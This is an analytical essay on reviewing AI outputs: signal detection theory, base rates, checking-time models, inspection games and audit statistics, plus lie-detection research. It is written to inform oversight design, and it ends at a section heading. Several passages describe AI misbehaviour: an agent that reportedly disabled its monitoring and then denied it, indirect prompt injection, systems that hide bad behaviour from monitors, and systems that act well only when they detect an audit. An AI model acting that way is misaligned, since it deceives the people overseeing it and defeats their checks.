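# Why mostly correct AI outputs lower scrutiny of the rare harmful one

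## The review problem and how detection is measured

Reviewing AI output means judging an AI system's work before anyone relies on it. The reviewer may be a person, such as a programmer reading AI-written code, or a second AI model. Most of what a capable system produces is sound, so the reviewer spends nearly all of the time confirming sound work. Review is meant to catch the few outputs that would do serious damage if they passed, such as a program with a hidden backdoor or a report that conceals a failed safety test. Psychologists have long studied two similar tasks, telling lies from truths and looking for rare targets. Their work raises the worry that a long run of sound outputs makes a reviewer less likely to catch a harmful one.

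AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task on their own, often pause for a user's approval before they continue. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents generate actions and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them. They describe "approval fatigue", in which users keep approving but stop paying close attention to what they approve. Having a reviewer therefore does not guarantee that an organisation has reliable review.

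### A stream of 1,000 outputs

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 10 of which are harmful, and a reviewer must accept or flag each one. The base rate of harm, also called its prevalence, is 1%. Flagging a harmful output is a hit, and accepting one is a miss. Flagging one of the 990 sound outputs is a false alarm.

If 10 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, a reviewer who accepts everything is 99% accurate but catches none of them. Counting only hits, meaning harmful outputs caught, is no better, because a reviewer who flags everything catches all 10 but also rejects all the useful work. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) face this problem in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, where they design tests of how well job candidates work with an AI assistant. A checking task that scored only hits would reward candidates for flagging indiscriminately, so the scoring also has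 to count false alarms, meaning sound outputs wrongly flagged.

Peh and colleagues take their solution from signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people perceive faint signals. In this theory, each output gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Harmful outputs give more evidence on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap because some sound outputs look odd and some harmful ones look fine. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, set out the two quantities that describe a reviewer in this theory. Discrimination, which they call sensitivity, is the distance between the two groups' average amounts of evidence. The criterion is the amount of evidence at which the reviewer starts to flag outputs.

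Both quantities can be worked out from the hit rate H (the share of harmful outputs flagged) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of sound outputs flagged). If the evidence in each group follows a bell curve of the same width, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where d′ is discrimination, c is the criterion, and z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of zero means that harmful and sound outputs look alike to the reviewer. A higher c means that the reviewer needs more evidence before flagging. "Stricter" is used in that sense from here on: a reviewer with a strict criterion flags little.

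| Reviewer | Hits (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Flags everything | 10 | 990 | 1.0% |
| Good discrimination, moderate criterion | 8 | 30 | 96.8% |
| Good discrimination, strict criterion | 5 | 3 | 99.2% |
| Poor discrimination, moderate criterion | 5 | 157 | 83.8% |

The reviewer with 8 hits and 30 false alarms has a discrimination (d′) of about 2.7 and a criterion (c) of about 0.5. If only the criterion changes, rising to about 1.4, hits fall to 5 and false alarms to 3. If only discrimination changes, falling to 1.0, hits also fall to 5, but false alarms rise to 157. The reviewer catches half of the harmful outputs in both cases, so the hit rate alone cannot distinguish them. Skinner and Giesbrecht note that in tests of sustained attention, worse discrimination and a stricter criterion both lower the detection rate,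 and only false alarms can separate them, because they rise in the first case and fall in the second. They add that this method fails if false alarms are already close to zero, since they then have no room to fall.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two measures to AI models that accept or reject other models' work. A reviewer's accuracy can change because it has become better at telling good work from bad or because it has become more inclined to reject work, and these cases have "opposite design implications". When harm is rare, a reviewer that catches less of it can even have higher accuracy. In the table, the strict reviewer misses half of the harmful outputs and has the best accuracy.

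Ten harmful outputs are also too few to measure a reviewer well. If a reviewer catches 5 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for their true hit rate runs from about 19% to 81%. Measurement is even harder in ordinary use, because nobody has a list of which outputs were harmful, and a miss looks just like a correct acceptance until the damage appears. Experimenters get around this by planting known errors in the material and checking whether reviewers catch them.

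### Inspecting, then flagging

So far the reviewer has been someone who weighs the evidence in every output. Real reviewers skip and skim. A reviewer catches a harmful output only by inspecting it and then, having inspected it, flagging it:

probability of catching it = probability of inspecting it × probability of flagging it once inspected

The formula assumes that the reviewer accepts whatever goes uninspected, as happens when someone clicks "approve" without reading. If the reviewer who flags 80% of harmful outputs on inspection now inspects only half of the stream, the probability of catching any given harmful output falls to 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. On average, the reviewer then catches 4 of the 10 harmful outputs. Better judgement could raise that average to 5 at most, because the reviewer can't catch harmful outputs without inspecting them.

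Inspection also comes in degrees. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models the checking of an AI draft as a search in which the chance of finding a defect that is present, after V minutes, is

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find one. The share of drafts that go out with an undetected defect is then the error rate multiplied by 1 − s(V). With Lijo's illustrative κ of 5 minutes, a reviewer who gives every output in the stream 5 minutes spends about 83 hours and lets through between 3 and 4 of the 10 harmful ones. At 2 minutes each the work takes 33 hours, and between 6 and 7 get through. Each further minute finds less than the one before.

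In Lijo's curve, the chance of detection approaches 100% as the reviewer spends more time looking. That fits an error anyone could find, such as a figure that doesn't match a company's accounts. But when a reviewer lacks the training to follow a proof, the chance of finding a subtle flaw in it levels off well below 100%.

### Three explanations of a miss

A harmful output can get past a reviewer for three reasons, and reviewing outputs that are nearly all correct affects each one differently.

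**Less checking effort** means that the reviewer doesn't open the output or spends little time on it. Someone who expects to find nothing has a reason to check less, particularly if every check takes time away from other work. Effort can be measured by minutes spent, sources looked up and tests run.

A reviewer with a stricter criterion notices something odd in an output but lets it go. If 99 outputs in 100 are sound, most oddities are harmless, and a reviewer who has learned this will want more evidence before raising an alarm. The reviewer can still spend as long on each output as before.

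**Poor discrimination** means that the reviewer examines a harmful output but cannot tell it from a sound one. Rarity might contribute indirectly, since a reviewer who seldom sees harmful outputs gets little practice in recognising them. It does not directly cause the problem, because the evidence inside an output is the same whether the other outputs are sound or harmful.

Radiology has a close precedent in a classification of errors that Harold Kundel and colleagues based on recordings of where clinicians look on an X-ray, described by Wu and Wolfe (2019) in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*. In a search error, the clinician never looks at the abnormality. In a recognition error, the clinician looks at it briefly and moves on. In a decision error, the clinician looks at it repeatedly or for a long time but still does not report it. Search errors are failures of inspection, while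 decision errors are failures to flag. Eye movements alone do not show whether a clinician who made a decision error wanted more evidence or could not tell a tumour from normal tissue.

The explanations are easy to confuse because skipping outputs can look like a change in the reviewer's judgment. If the reviewer with 8 hits and 30 false alarms now inspects only half of the outputs and judges those exactly as before, hits fall to 4 and false alarms to 15. As a result, d′ falls from 2.7 to 1.9 and c rises from 0.5 to 1.2. The reviewer seems to have become both less able to tell harmful outputs from harmless ones and more reluctant to flag, although only the number of outputs inspected has changed. A study that records only accept-or-flag decisions can't rule out skipping, so it needs a separate measure of checking effort.

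The distinction matters because each problem needs a different remedy. If reviewers make too little effort, an organisation can give each of them fewer outputs, make each check quicker, or require evidence that the check took place. If their criterion for flagging is too strict, it can make raising an alarm less burdensome, or send doubtful items to a second reader so that a flag no longer means a rejection. Poor discrimination requires better evidence or a more capable reviewer, and urging vigilance may only do harm. Suppose a manager tells the reviewer with a d′ of 1.0 to catch 8 of the 10 harmful outputs instead of 5. The reviewer can do so only by flagging more outputs of every kind, which raises false alarms from 157 to about 433, nearly half of the sound outputs.

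Two terms from lie-detection research bear on these explanations. According to truth-default theory, as Levine (2021) summarises it in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, people passively accept what others tell them and do not consider the possibility of deceit unless something prompts them to. This state, in which people make no judgement about honesty, is the truth-default. Truth bias is the tendency, when people do judge messages, to judge them honest whether or not they are. It can persist, in weaker form, after someone has warned people about lies and asked them to decide.

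### Mistakes, deception and outside attacks

The 10 harmful outputs in the stream may have different causes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts risks partly by whether anyone involved is an adversary. One category is mistakes, in which nobody is. In the paper's example, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.

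A deceptive output is one produced to make the reviewer believe something false. Shah and colleagues treat deception as one kind of misalignment, which covers any harm that an AI system knowingly causes against its developer's intent, including harm it does not try to hide. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes a possible example, in which an OpenAI agent migrating a program removed a monitoring component and then told the user that it had not. OpenAI has no satisfying explanation for the behaviour, so it is unclear whether the agent was deceiving the user or was mistaken about what it had done.

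In an outside attack, the adversary is a third party. For instance, someone might hide an instruction in a web page so that an AI agent that reads the page while writing code adds a link to malicious software. This is indirect prompt injection. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes it among attacks on generative AI, and an OECD summary of the taxonomy lists it with direct prompt injection and supply chain attacks. The agent's code may look like ordinary work, and the agent may have no aim of its own to deceive.

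The most important question for the reviewer is whether anything has shaped the output to pass review. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, distinguishes reliable computer programs, which have to survive random faults, from secure ones, which have to survive an intelligent opponent who tries to make them fail "in the worst possible way at the worst possible time".

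Suppose a harmful output can take any of 20 forms and the reviewer recognises 16 of them. Mistakes arise regardless of what the reviewer recognises, so if they are spread evenly across the forms, the reviewer catches 80% of them. An adversary who has learned the reviewer's habits will use only the other four forms, and the same reviewer, working just as hard, will catch none. In signal detection terms, the adversary has lowered the reviewer's discrimination by making harmful outputs look more like sound ones. The adversary can also exploit differences in how closely the reviewer reads each part. If the reviewer always reads the first page of a report closely and skims the appendix, the adversary will put the false statement in the appendix. Choosing at random which parts to read closely removes that advantage, but the reviewer will still miss the four unrecognised forms.

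Past performance is also weaker evidence of how an AI system will behave if the system is adversarial. If a system makes mistakes at a steady rate, a long run of sound outputs is a good reason to expect the next one to be sound. Shah and colleagues therefore expect standard engineering practice, such as testing, to drastically reduce the risk from mistakes. But a system that can wait for a valuable moment to cause harm could produce the same clean record, and reviewers could become less careful as a result.

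Mistakes and deception are harder to tell apart than these cases suggest. A mistake can look convincing by accident, like a fabricated citation in the correct format. Training can also favour outputs that get past a reviewer. Shah and colleagues warn that if developers use a monitor's verdicts as a training signal, the AI system may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

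## What formal models predict when harm is rare

A reviewer who relaxes after a long run of sound outputs may be responding sensibly. Formal models help separate a sensible response from an error because they derive the best review policy from the reviewer's goal. As harm becomes rarer, the best policy often misses a larger share of the harmful outputs but lets fewer through in total.

### What a flag means

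Bayes' rule gives the probability that an output is harmful once a reviewer has flagged it. With base rate p, hit rate H and false-alarm rate F,

share of flags that are real = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

The reviewer flags 8 of the 10 harmful outputs in the stream and 30 of the 990 sound ones, so H is 80% and F is about 3%. We can hold both rates fixed and change the base rate.

| Base rate | Harmful outputs in 1,000 | Hits | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
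|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 400 | 15 | 96% |
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 30 | 21% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.8 | 30 | 2.6% |

The reviewer judges outputs the same way in every row. At a base rate of 50%, a flag is close to proof of harm, but at 0.1% there are about 38 false alarms for every correct flag. A better hit rate would barely help at 0.1%, because even if the reviewer caught every harmful output, only 3.2% of flags would be correct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3% to 0.08% for half the flags to be correct. The Park-Levine model of lie detection applies similar arithmetic to overall accuracy.

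On hard review tasks, false-alarm rates can be far above 3%. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), Shenoy, Zang and colleagues asked people to judge whether a researcher had sabotaged an experiment. At one cut-off, these auditors flagged 51% of the sabotaged projects and 31% of the honest ones. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of projects were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of the flags raised at a similar cut-off would be correct, little better than picking projects at random.

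Software detectors have the same difficulty. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it ranks a random attacked run above a random clean one about 88% of the time. When 2% of runs are attacks, the detector raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one. When 0.1% are attacks, only 0.4% of its alerts are real. The false-alarm rate also depends on what the clean runs look like. The detector flags 12% of ordinary clean runs but 39% of clean runs that resemble attacks ("hard negatives"), so an organisation can't assume that a published false-alarm rate will hold for its own runs.

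A flag that is probably wrong may still deserve a follow-up. At a base rate of 0.1%, the reviewer's flags lead to about 39 investigations for every harmful output found. If each investigation takes 10 minutes, that is six and a half hours of work, which is worthwhile to find a backdoor in a bank's software but not a misspelt name in a memo.

### How much evidence to require

Signal detection theory brings in those stakes. If x is the evidence in an output, flagging is the better choice when

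P(harmful | x) × (value of a hit + cost of a miss) > P(sound | x) × (value of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm)

The left side is the benefit of flagging a harmful output instead of passing it, weighted by the chance that this output is harmful. The right side is the benefit of passing a sound output instead of flagging it, weighted by the chance that this one is sound. Applying Bayes' rule to both probabilities gives a threshold for the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be in a harmful output than in a sound one. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, derive the threshold that earns the most on average. In the terms used here it is

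β = [(1 − p)/p] × [(value of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

At a β of 1, the neutral criterion, the reviewer flags an output as soon as the evidence fits a harmful one better than a sound one. At a base rate p of 1%, (1 − p)/p is 99, so if hits and correct passes carry no reward, β falls to 1 only when a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 0.1%, a miss has to be 999 times as bad.

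The matching value of c is the natural logarithm of β divided by d′. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2.7, the best criterion on the stream with 10 harmful outputs depends on the penalty for a miss as follows.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best β | Best c | Hits (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 1 |
| 24 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 30 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 | 9.1 | 86 |
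| 1,000 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 9.9 | 303 |

If a miss is no worse than a false alarm, the best policy lets through more than six of the 10 harmful outputs. The reviewer with 8 hits and 30 false alarms is acting as if a miss is as bad as about 24 false alarms. If a miss is actually as bad as 99 false alarms, that reviewer's errors over the whole stream are equivalent to 228 false alarms, compared with 172 at the neutral criterion and 498 for the strict reviewer with 5 hits and 3 false alarms.

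If the base rate falls tenfold to 0.1% and a miss is still as bad as 24 false alarms, the best β rises from about 4 to about 42. This moves c from 0.5 to 1.4 and lowers the hit rate from 80% to about 50%. A reviewer who misses half of the harmful outputs may therefore be setting the criterion correctly. Because harmful outputs are rarer, the expected number of misses per 1,000 outputs still falls, from 2 to 0.5. The same strict criterion would be an error if the base rate had not fallen and the reviewer only believed it had.

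A reviewer who discriminates poorly should also set a stricter criterion for flagging outputs. At a base rate of 1%, if a miss is 24 times as bad as a false alarm, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.0 should set c at 1.4 and would catch about 2 of the 10 harmful outputs. If the two errors were equally bad, c would be 4.6 and the reviewer should approve practically everything. Maniscalco and colleagues point out that the best criterion becomes extreme as d′ approaches zero when the base rates are unequal. Evidence that barely separates harmful from sound outputs gives the reviewer little reason to depart from the base rate. A reviewer who approves everything may therefore be responding sensibly to poor discrimination.

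People do not follow this rule closely. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) notes that when experimenters vary the payoffs in detection tasks, people do not easily adapt their criterion. It also cites research in which people overestimate how often rare events occur, which would lead reviewers to flag too much. Reviewers who flag too little may be responding to their own payoffs. If colleagues complain about every false alarm and nobody traces a miss back to the person who approved it, a miss affects that person very little, however much it harms the organisation.

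### How long to look

The criterion matters only for outputs that the reviewer has examined. In Lijo's model of checking as a search, the reviewer decides how long to examine each draft. The model assumes that

- a draft has at most one defect that matters;
- the chance of finding a defect within V minutes is, as before, s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ);
- a found defect takes R minutes to repair, and the repaired draft is sound;
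- an unfound defect costs c minutes later on, often to someone else;
- the reviewer knows the error rate q, which is the base rate under another name, and commits in advance to the V that minimises total expected minutes, including the later cost.

The model also leaves out false alarms. Apart from the time spent writing the request and waiting for the draft, the expected number of minutes is

V + q[s(V)R + (1 − s(V))c]

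One more minute of checking costs a minute. It also turns up a defect with probability (q/κ)e^(−V/κ), and each defect found saves c − R minutes. The reviewer should stop when the cost and the saving are equal:

(q/κ)e^(−V/κ) × (c − R) = 1

Solving for V gives the best checking time,

V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

If q is below q†, even the first minute of checking saves less than a minute on average, so the reviewer should not check at all. Lijo illustrates this with an average search time κ of 5 minutes, a repair time of 10 minutes and a later loss of 600 minutes, which put q† at about 0.85%. For 1,000 outputs, those numbers give the following results.

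| Error rate q | Harmful outputs | Best checking time per output | Total checking time | Harmful outputs let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 17.8 minutes | 297 hours | 8.5 |
| 10% | 100 | 12.3 minutes | 206 hours | 8.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.8 minutes | 14 hours | 8.5 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column stays the same until q falls below q†. The reviewer stops once the probability that the draft contains an undetected defect has fallen to q†, because another minute of checking is then no longer worth the time. A bad drafter's work starts with a higher probability of a defect, so it takes longer to check, but the reviewer still stops at q†. Better drafts therefore save time, about 11.5 minutes per draft for each tenfold fall in the error rate. They reduce the number of escaped defects only once the reviewer has stopped checking altogether. Real checking can be less gradual than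 this, and an AI reviewer in Lijo's own experiment mostly checked either everything or nothing.

At an error rate of 1%, the best reviewer in this example spends 50 seconds on each output and catches one or two of the 10 harmful ones. The reviewer spends so little time because the example treats an escaped defect as a loss of only ten hours of work. If the loss is 1,000 hours instead, q† falls to about 0.008%, the reviewer should spend 24 minutes on each output, and the expected number of escapes on the whole stream is less than 0.1. Making outputs easier to check also reduces escapes. If κ falls from 5 minutes to 2 while the loss stays at ten hours, escapes on the 1% stream fall from 8.5 to 3.4. The reviewer then spends more time on each output, about 2.2 minutes, because checking is more effective per minute.

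The model also puts a price on misplaced trust. Suppose the reviewer believes that the error rate is q/m when it is really q. Provided that the reviewer still checks at all, checking time falls by κ ln m, escapes rise m-fold, and the net loss per draft is

κ(m − 1 − ln m)

When κ is 5 minutes and m is 10, the reviewer appears to save about 12 minutes per draft but actually loses 33.5 after accounting for the extra defects. If 10% of outputs are harmful and the reviewer believes that 1% are, 85 harmful outputs get through instead of 8.5. A reviewer who trusts the drafter ten times too little loses only about 7 minutes per draft.

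In a stream of 1,000 outputs where 1% are harmful and each harmful one that gets through causes a ten-hour loss, tenfold over-trust does little damage. The reviewer stops checking, so 10 harmful outputs get through instead of 8.5, and the net loss is a little over an hour for the whole stream. If each one causes a 1,000-hour loss, the net loss is again 33.5 minutes per output, or about 560 hours in total. Overconfidence after a good run therefore does the most damage when the rare failure is severe.

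Lijo finds that the escape rate is no longer constant under other detection curves. It also varies if the reviewer stops at the first defect found instead of committing to a fixed time. In that case, 0.60% of drafts go out with a defect when the error rate is 30% and 0.84% when it is 2%, so better drafts lead to slightly more escapes. Over-trust, however, never lengthens the work or reduces escapes under any detection curve.

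Defects that a reviewer cannot find change the result more. If the reviewer would miss a fifth of defects however long they searched, about 68 defective outputs in 1,000 get through at an error rate of 30% and about 28 at 10%, so better drafts do mean fewer escapes. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of court and bar rules on AI, describes a related problem in legal drafting. A reviewer can look up a citation to see whether the case exists, but nothing in a brief points to a controlling case that it leaves out. Finding the omission means redoing the research, so κ is about as long as the original task.

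*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a similar model, in which a worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI system and verify the result, or delegate it without verifying. Under some conditions, delegating is better than working by hand only if the worker verifies the result, so a worker who stops verifying would do better not to use the AI system at all.

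### When the adversary responds to the reviewer

All of these models assume that harmful outputs arrive at a rate that doesn't depend on the reviewer. An adversary, however, can change that rate in response to the reviewer. Game theorists have studied this situation since the 1960s, when they began analysing arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents it as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing.

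*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) models crime and policing as a simple game. Applied to AI review, an adversary chooses whether to make an output harmful, and a reviewer chooses whether to inspect it. The adversary gains g from a harmful output, but also incurs a penalty L, which is larger than g, if the reviewer inspects it. The reviewer loses k for each inspection and gains r, which is larger than k, for each harmful output caught. Inspection always reveals harm.

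Neither player can settle on a single choice. If the reviewer always inspects, the adversary sends only sound outputs, and inspecting them is a waste. If the reviewer never inspects, the adversary always attacks. In equilibrium both act at random, each with the probability that leaves the other with nothing to gain by switching. Let x be the probability that an output is harmful and y the probability that the reviewer inspects it. Inspecting earns the reviewer xr − k on average, and not inspecting earns zero. An attack earns the adversary g − yL, and a sound output earns zero. Setting each expression to zero gives

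x = k/r and y = g/L

Suppose an inspection takes 20 minutes and catching a harmful output saves 2,000 minutes, while the adversary gains 30 from an attack and loses 100 if caught. Then 1% of outputs are harmful, or 10 of the 1,000 in the stream. The reviewer inspects 30% of outputs at random and so catches 3 of the 10 on average.

In the formula, the reviewer's inspection rate depends only on the adversary's gain and penalty, not on how many outputs have been sound so far. If a successful attack becomes twice as valuable, the reviewer has to inspect 60% of outputs, even though harmful ones are no more common than before. Suppose that after several hundred sound outputs the reviewer cuts inspection from 30% to 20%. The adversary's average payoff from an attack rises from zero to 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 10, so the adversary attacks every time. The reviewer had attributed the good record to the system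 alone, when the inspections had helped to produce it.

Ishikawa and Fontanari model this process over time in populations whose members copy whoever is doing better. When crime falls below k/r, inspectors do worse than non-inspectors, so their numbers fall and crime rises again. If there are far fewer inspectors than citizens and crime starts below that threshold, the population ends up consisting entirely of criminals. One reviewer checking one AI system is a different case, so this result is at most a warning about where rare harm and falling inspection can lead.

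*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models an inspector who has fewer visits than periods and must decide when to use them. The best strategy depends only on how many periods and visits remain, not on whether a violation occurred in an uninspected period, which the inspector would normally not know.

Inspection also has to be hard to predict. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, analyses ticket checks on public transport in Munich. In equilibrium, the operator checks each passenger with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, and the actual figures roughly matched this. The fines should then have covered the cost of the inspectors, but they covered only about half. Avenhaus attributes this partly to habitual fare dodgers, who often recognise the inspectors before the check begins.

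The reviewer can do better than the equilibrium by committing to a policy in advance. Avenhaus and *Recursive Inspection Games* both show that an inspector who makes a credible commitment induces the other side to obey the rules. In the example, a binding commitment to inspect 31% of outputs would give every attack an expected loss, so an adversary who calculated correctly would send none. The inspections would then find nothing. A manager who judged the programme by its catches would be tempted to cancel it, and if the manager did, the attacks would start again.

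Deterrence has limits that more inspection can't remove. If inspection detects only 80% of the harmful outputs it covers, the reviewer must inspect 37.5% of outputs instead of 30%. If it detects fewer than 30%, even inspecting every output would not deter this adversary. The penalty must also matter to the adversary. For an AI system, the closest equivalent to a fine is retraining or withdrawal by its developer, and it is hard to establish how much that prospect would affect a given system's behavior. If the effect is too small, inspection reduces harm only by catching harmful outputs.

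### How many clean audits are enough

When no adversary is involved, a clean record can justify less checking, and statistics gives the price. If a share q of outputs is harmful, the probability that n randomly chosen audits all come back clean is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the audits have not ruled out at 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a reviewer who thoroughly audits 1,000 outputs and finds nothing wrong can rule out a harm rate above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The next 1,000 outputs could still include 3 harmful ones. It takes 299 clean audits to rule out a rate of 1% and nearly 3,000 to rule out 0.1%.

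*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to public sets of prompts for testing whether AI models give harmful answers. A model that gives harmful answers at a rate of 0.1% has a 73% chance of giving none on a set of 313 prompts. Even on the largest set reviewed, which has 2,100 prompts, that chance is still above 5%. If a model gives no harmful answers on that set, the result shows with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than 0.14%.

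In Lijo's example, the reviewer should stop checking only if the error rate is below 0.85%, and showing that takes 352 clean audits on the same kind of task. More audits are needed when an escaped defect does more harm, about 36,000 if it wastes 1,000 hours instead of ten.

Outputs that someone approved without reading don't count towards these totals, so 1,000 approvals with no complaints may include no audits at all. If an audit finds only 80% of the defects present, the total of 352 rises to about 440. The audits must also be independent samples of the work in question. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero failure rates reported by AI developers, and notes that one of them comes from repeated runs of a single task. It concludes more generally that a count of zero means little without the sampling rule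 and a definition of the behaviour in question.

The bound fails if the system behaves differently when it is audited. Suppose a system produces no harmful outputs when it detects an audit, but 5% of its other outputs are harmful. A thousand clean audits would correctly show that the rate under audit is below 0.3%, while 50 of every 1,000 unaudited outputs would be harmful. This requires only that the system can tell when it is being audited, as Munich's fare dodgers could, and some AI models do detect when they are being tested.

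### When a good record justifies less checking

Under a 2024 American Bar Association opinion, which Williams analyses, a lawyer may verify an AI tool's work less if earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". In the formal models, such a basis would first require knowing how much harm a failure does. A reviewer who puts the harm from an escaped defect at ten hours when it is really 1,000 will stop checking at an error rate of 0.85%, which is about a hundred times too high.

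The error rate must also stay at the level measured in the audits. Williams observes that New York's court and bar documents call for error rates that do not yet exist, and argues that a judgement about one generated document does not carry over to another. This argument seems too strong for a tool that extracts the same figures from similar invoices every day. It is more convincing for legal work, where a good record on contract summaries is weak evidence about appeal briefs. Even on uniform work, an update to the AI system can suddenly change the error rate. A reviewer who has stopped routine checking could still audit 50 random outputs in every 1,000. Such a sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one harmful output if the error rate rose to 5%, but only about a 40% chance if it rose to 1%.

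Neither safeguard is enough against an adversary that can choose its moment, so the inspection rate has to rise with what the adversary could gain. Avenhaus reports a similar result from arms control, where inspectors should put the most effort into the areas where a violator would gain the most, which is also where violations concentrate. For AI output, that means still inspecting a change to a payment system closely after a thousand harmless changes to a website.

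## Lie-detection experiments: belief by default and accuracy near chance

The formal models take a reviewer's discrimination and criterion as given. Psychologists have measured both in people who judge whether a speaker is lying. These judges are slightly inclined to believe the speaker, but their bigger problem is that they can barely tell lies from truths.

### The standard experiment

In the standard experiment, some volunteers (the senders) lie or tell the truth on camera, for example about their opinions or an event they saw. Other volunteers (the judges) watch the recordings and decide whether the sender is lying in each one. Half of the statements are usually lies, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The judges have never met the senders, have no lie detector or special training, and cannot look anything up.

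*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. In a typical study, 41 judges each assessed 16 statements, and a typical statement lasted 52 seconds. On average, judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. This gap, called the veracity effect, makes overall accuracy depend on how common lies are.

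If we treat a lie as the harmful item, the judges' hit rate is 47% and their false-alarm rate is 39%. Bond and DePaulo put the average d′ at 0.24, less than a tenth of the good reviewer's 2.7 in the earlier example. The two rates imply a criterion c of about 0.2, so judges needed only slightly more evidence than an unbiased judge would to call something a lie. With the same d′ and equal numbers of lies and truths, an unbiased judge would be right 54.8% of the time, barely above the 54.5% that judges achieved in the same samples. Nearly all of the errors in these experiments therefore come from poor discrimination between lies and truths.

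Accuracy varies little from one study to the next. The best group of judges averaged 73% and the worst 31%, but much of that spread comes from small samples. Bond and DePaulo estimate a true standard deviation between studies of only 4.5 percentage points, and they attribute the occasional report of 70% accuracy to luck on short tests.

In a second meta-analysis in 2008, Bond and DePaulo found that individual judges differ much more in how readily they believe than in how well they tell lies from truths. Similarly, across the studies in their 2006 paper, judges tended to doubt more of the truths in studies where they caught more of the lies (accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths correlated at −0.53). Someone who catches an unusual number of lies may therefore just be suspicious.

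Professionals do not seem to detect lies better than other people. The 2006 data include 2,842 people whose work exposes them to lies, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors. In the 19 studies where professionals and other people judged the same statements, the professionals were no more accurate. Across all the studies they were slightly more sceptical, believing 52% of statements against 56% for everyone else. The psychologist Paul Ekman, whose work Bond and DePaulo review, partly blames inadequate feedback for failures to detect lies. A customs officer who believes a smuggler, for instance, seldom learns of the mistake.

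### Truth-default theory

Every judge in the standard experiment has to say whether the speaker is lying, which nobody asks people to do in ordinary conversation. Communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory starts from that difference.

A listener stays in the truth-default, never considering that a statement might be a lie, until something triggers suspicion. The trigger can be an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, a story that contradicts itself or the known facts, a warning from someone else, or an experimenter's question about honesty. Without a trigger, the listener believes every statement and so misjudges only the lies.

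Once something triggers suspicion, the listener starts to judge whether the speaker is lying, and accuracy depends on the evidence the listener uses. Levine expects quick, intuitive judgements to follow the speaker's demeanour (the overall impression given by voice, expression and manner). These judgements stay close to chance. Slower judgements can draw on what the speaker said, and they are as accurate as the available facts and context allow.

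Levine writes in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that he first saw truth bias as flawed or lazy thinking but later concluded that it is useful, because people could not communicate if they doubted everything and most people are honest most of the time. In *When to believe lies*, an essay for IAI, he calls assessing every piece of incoming information "an unthinkable burden". He also reports in *Deception and Deception Detection* that a few prolific liars tell most lies, so a listener who believes an ordinary person is usually right.

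In Levine's view, suspicion helps where deception is common or especially damaging, and trust is an advantage elsewhere. The formula for β describes a reviewer who weighs both factors, as the base rate and the harm done by a miss. A listener in the truth-default doesn't weigh either, and so will believe a lie that could do a hundred times the usual harm as readily as any other, unless the stakes trigger suspicion.

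The theory is difficult to test because asking people about honesty makes them think about deception, and the researcher wants to observe them when they aren't thinking about it. Levine's favourite evidence comes from experiments in which a research assistant poses as a fellow participant. Real participants almost never suspect the assistant, so their accuracy at detecting this lie is "near zero, not 54%". This is an observation from running experiments, without a comparison group, and some participants may have had doubts they didn't mention. It does show that people can pay attention to a situation and still never ask whether someone in it is lying. Street argues instead that truth bias is an adaptive response to uncertainty, not a default.

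### Why accuracy stays near chance

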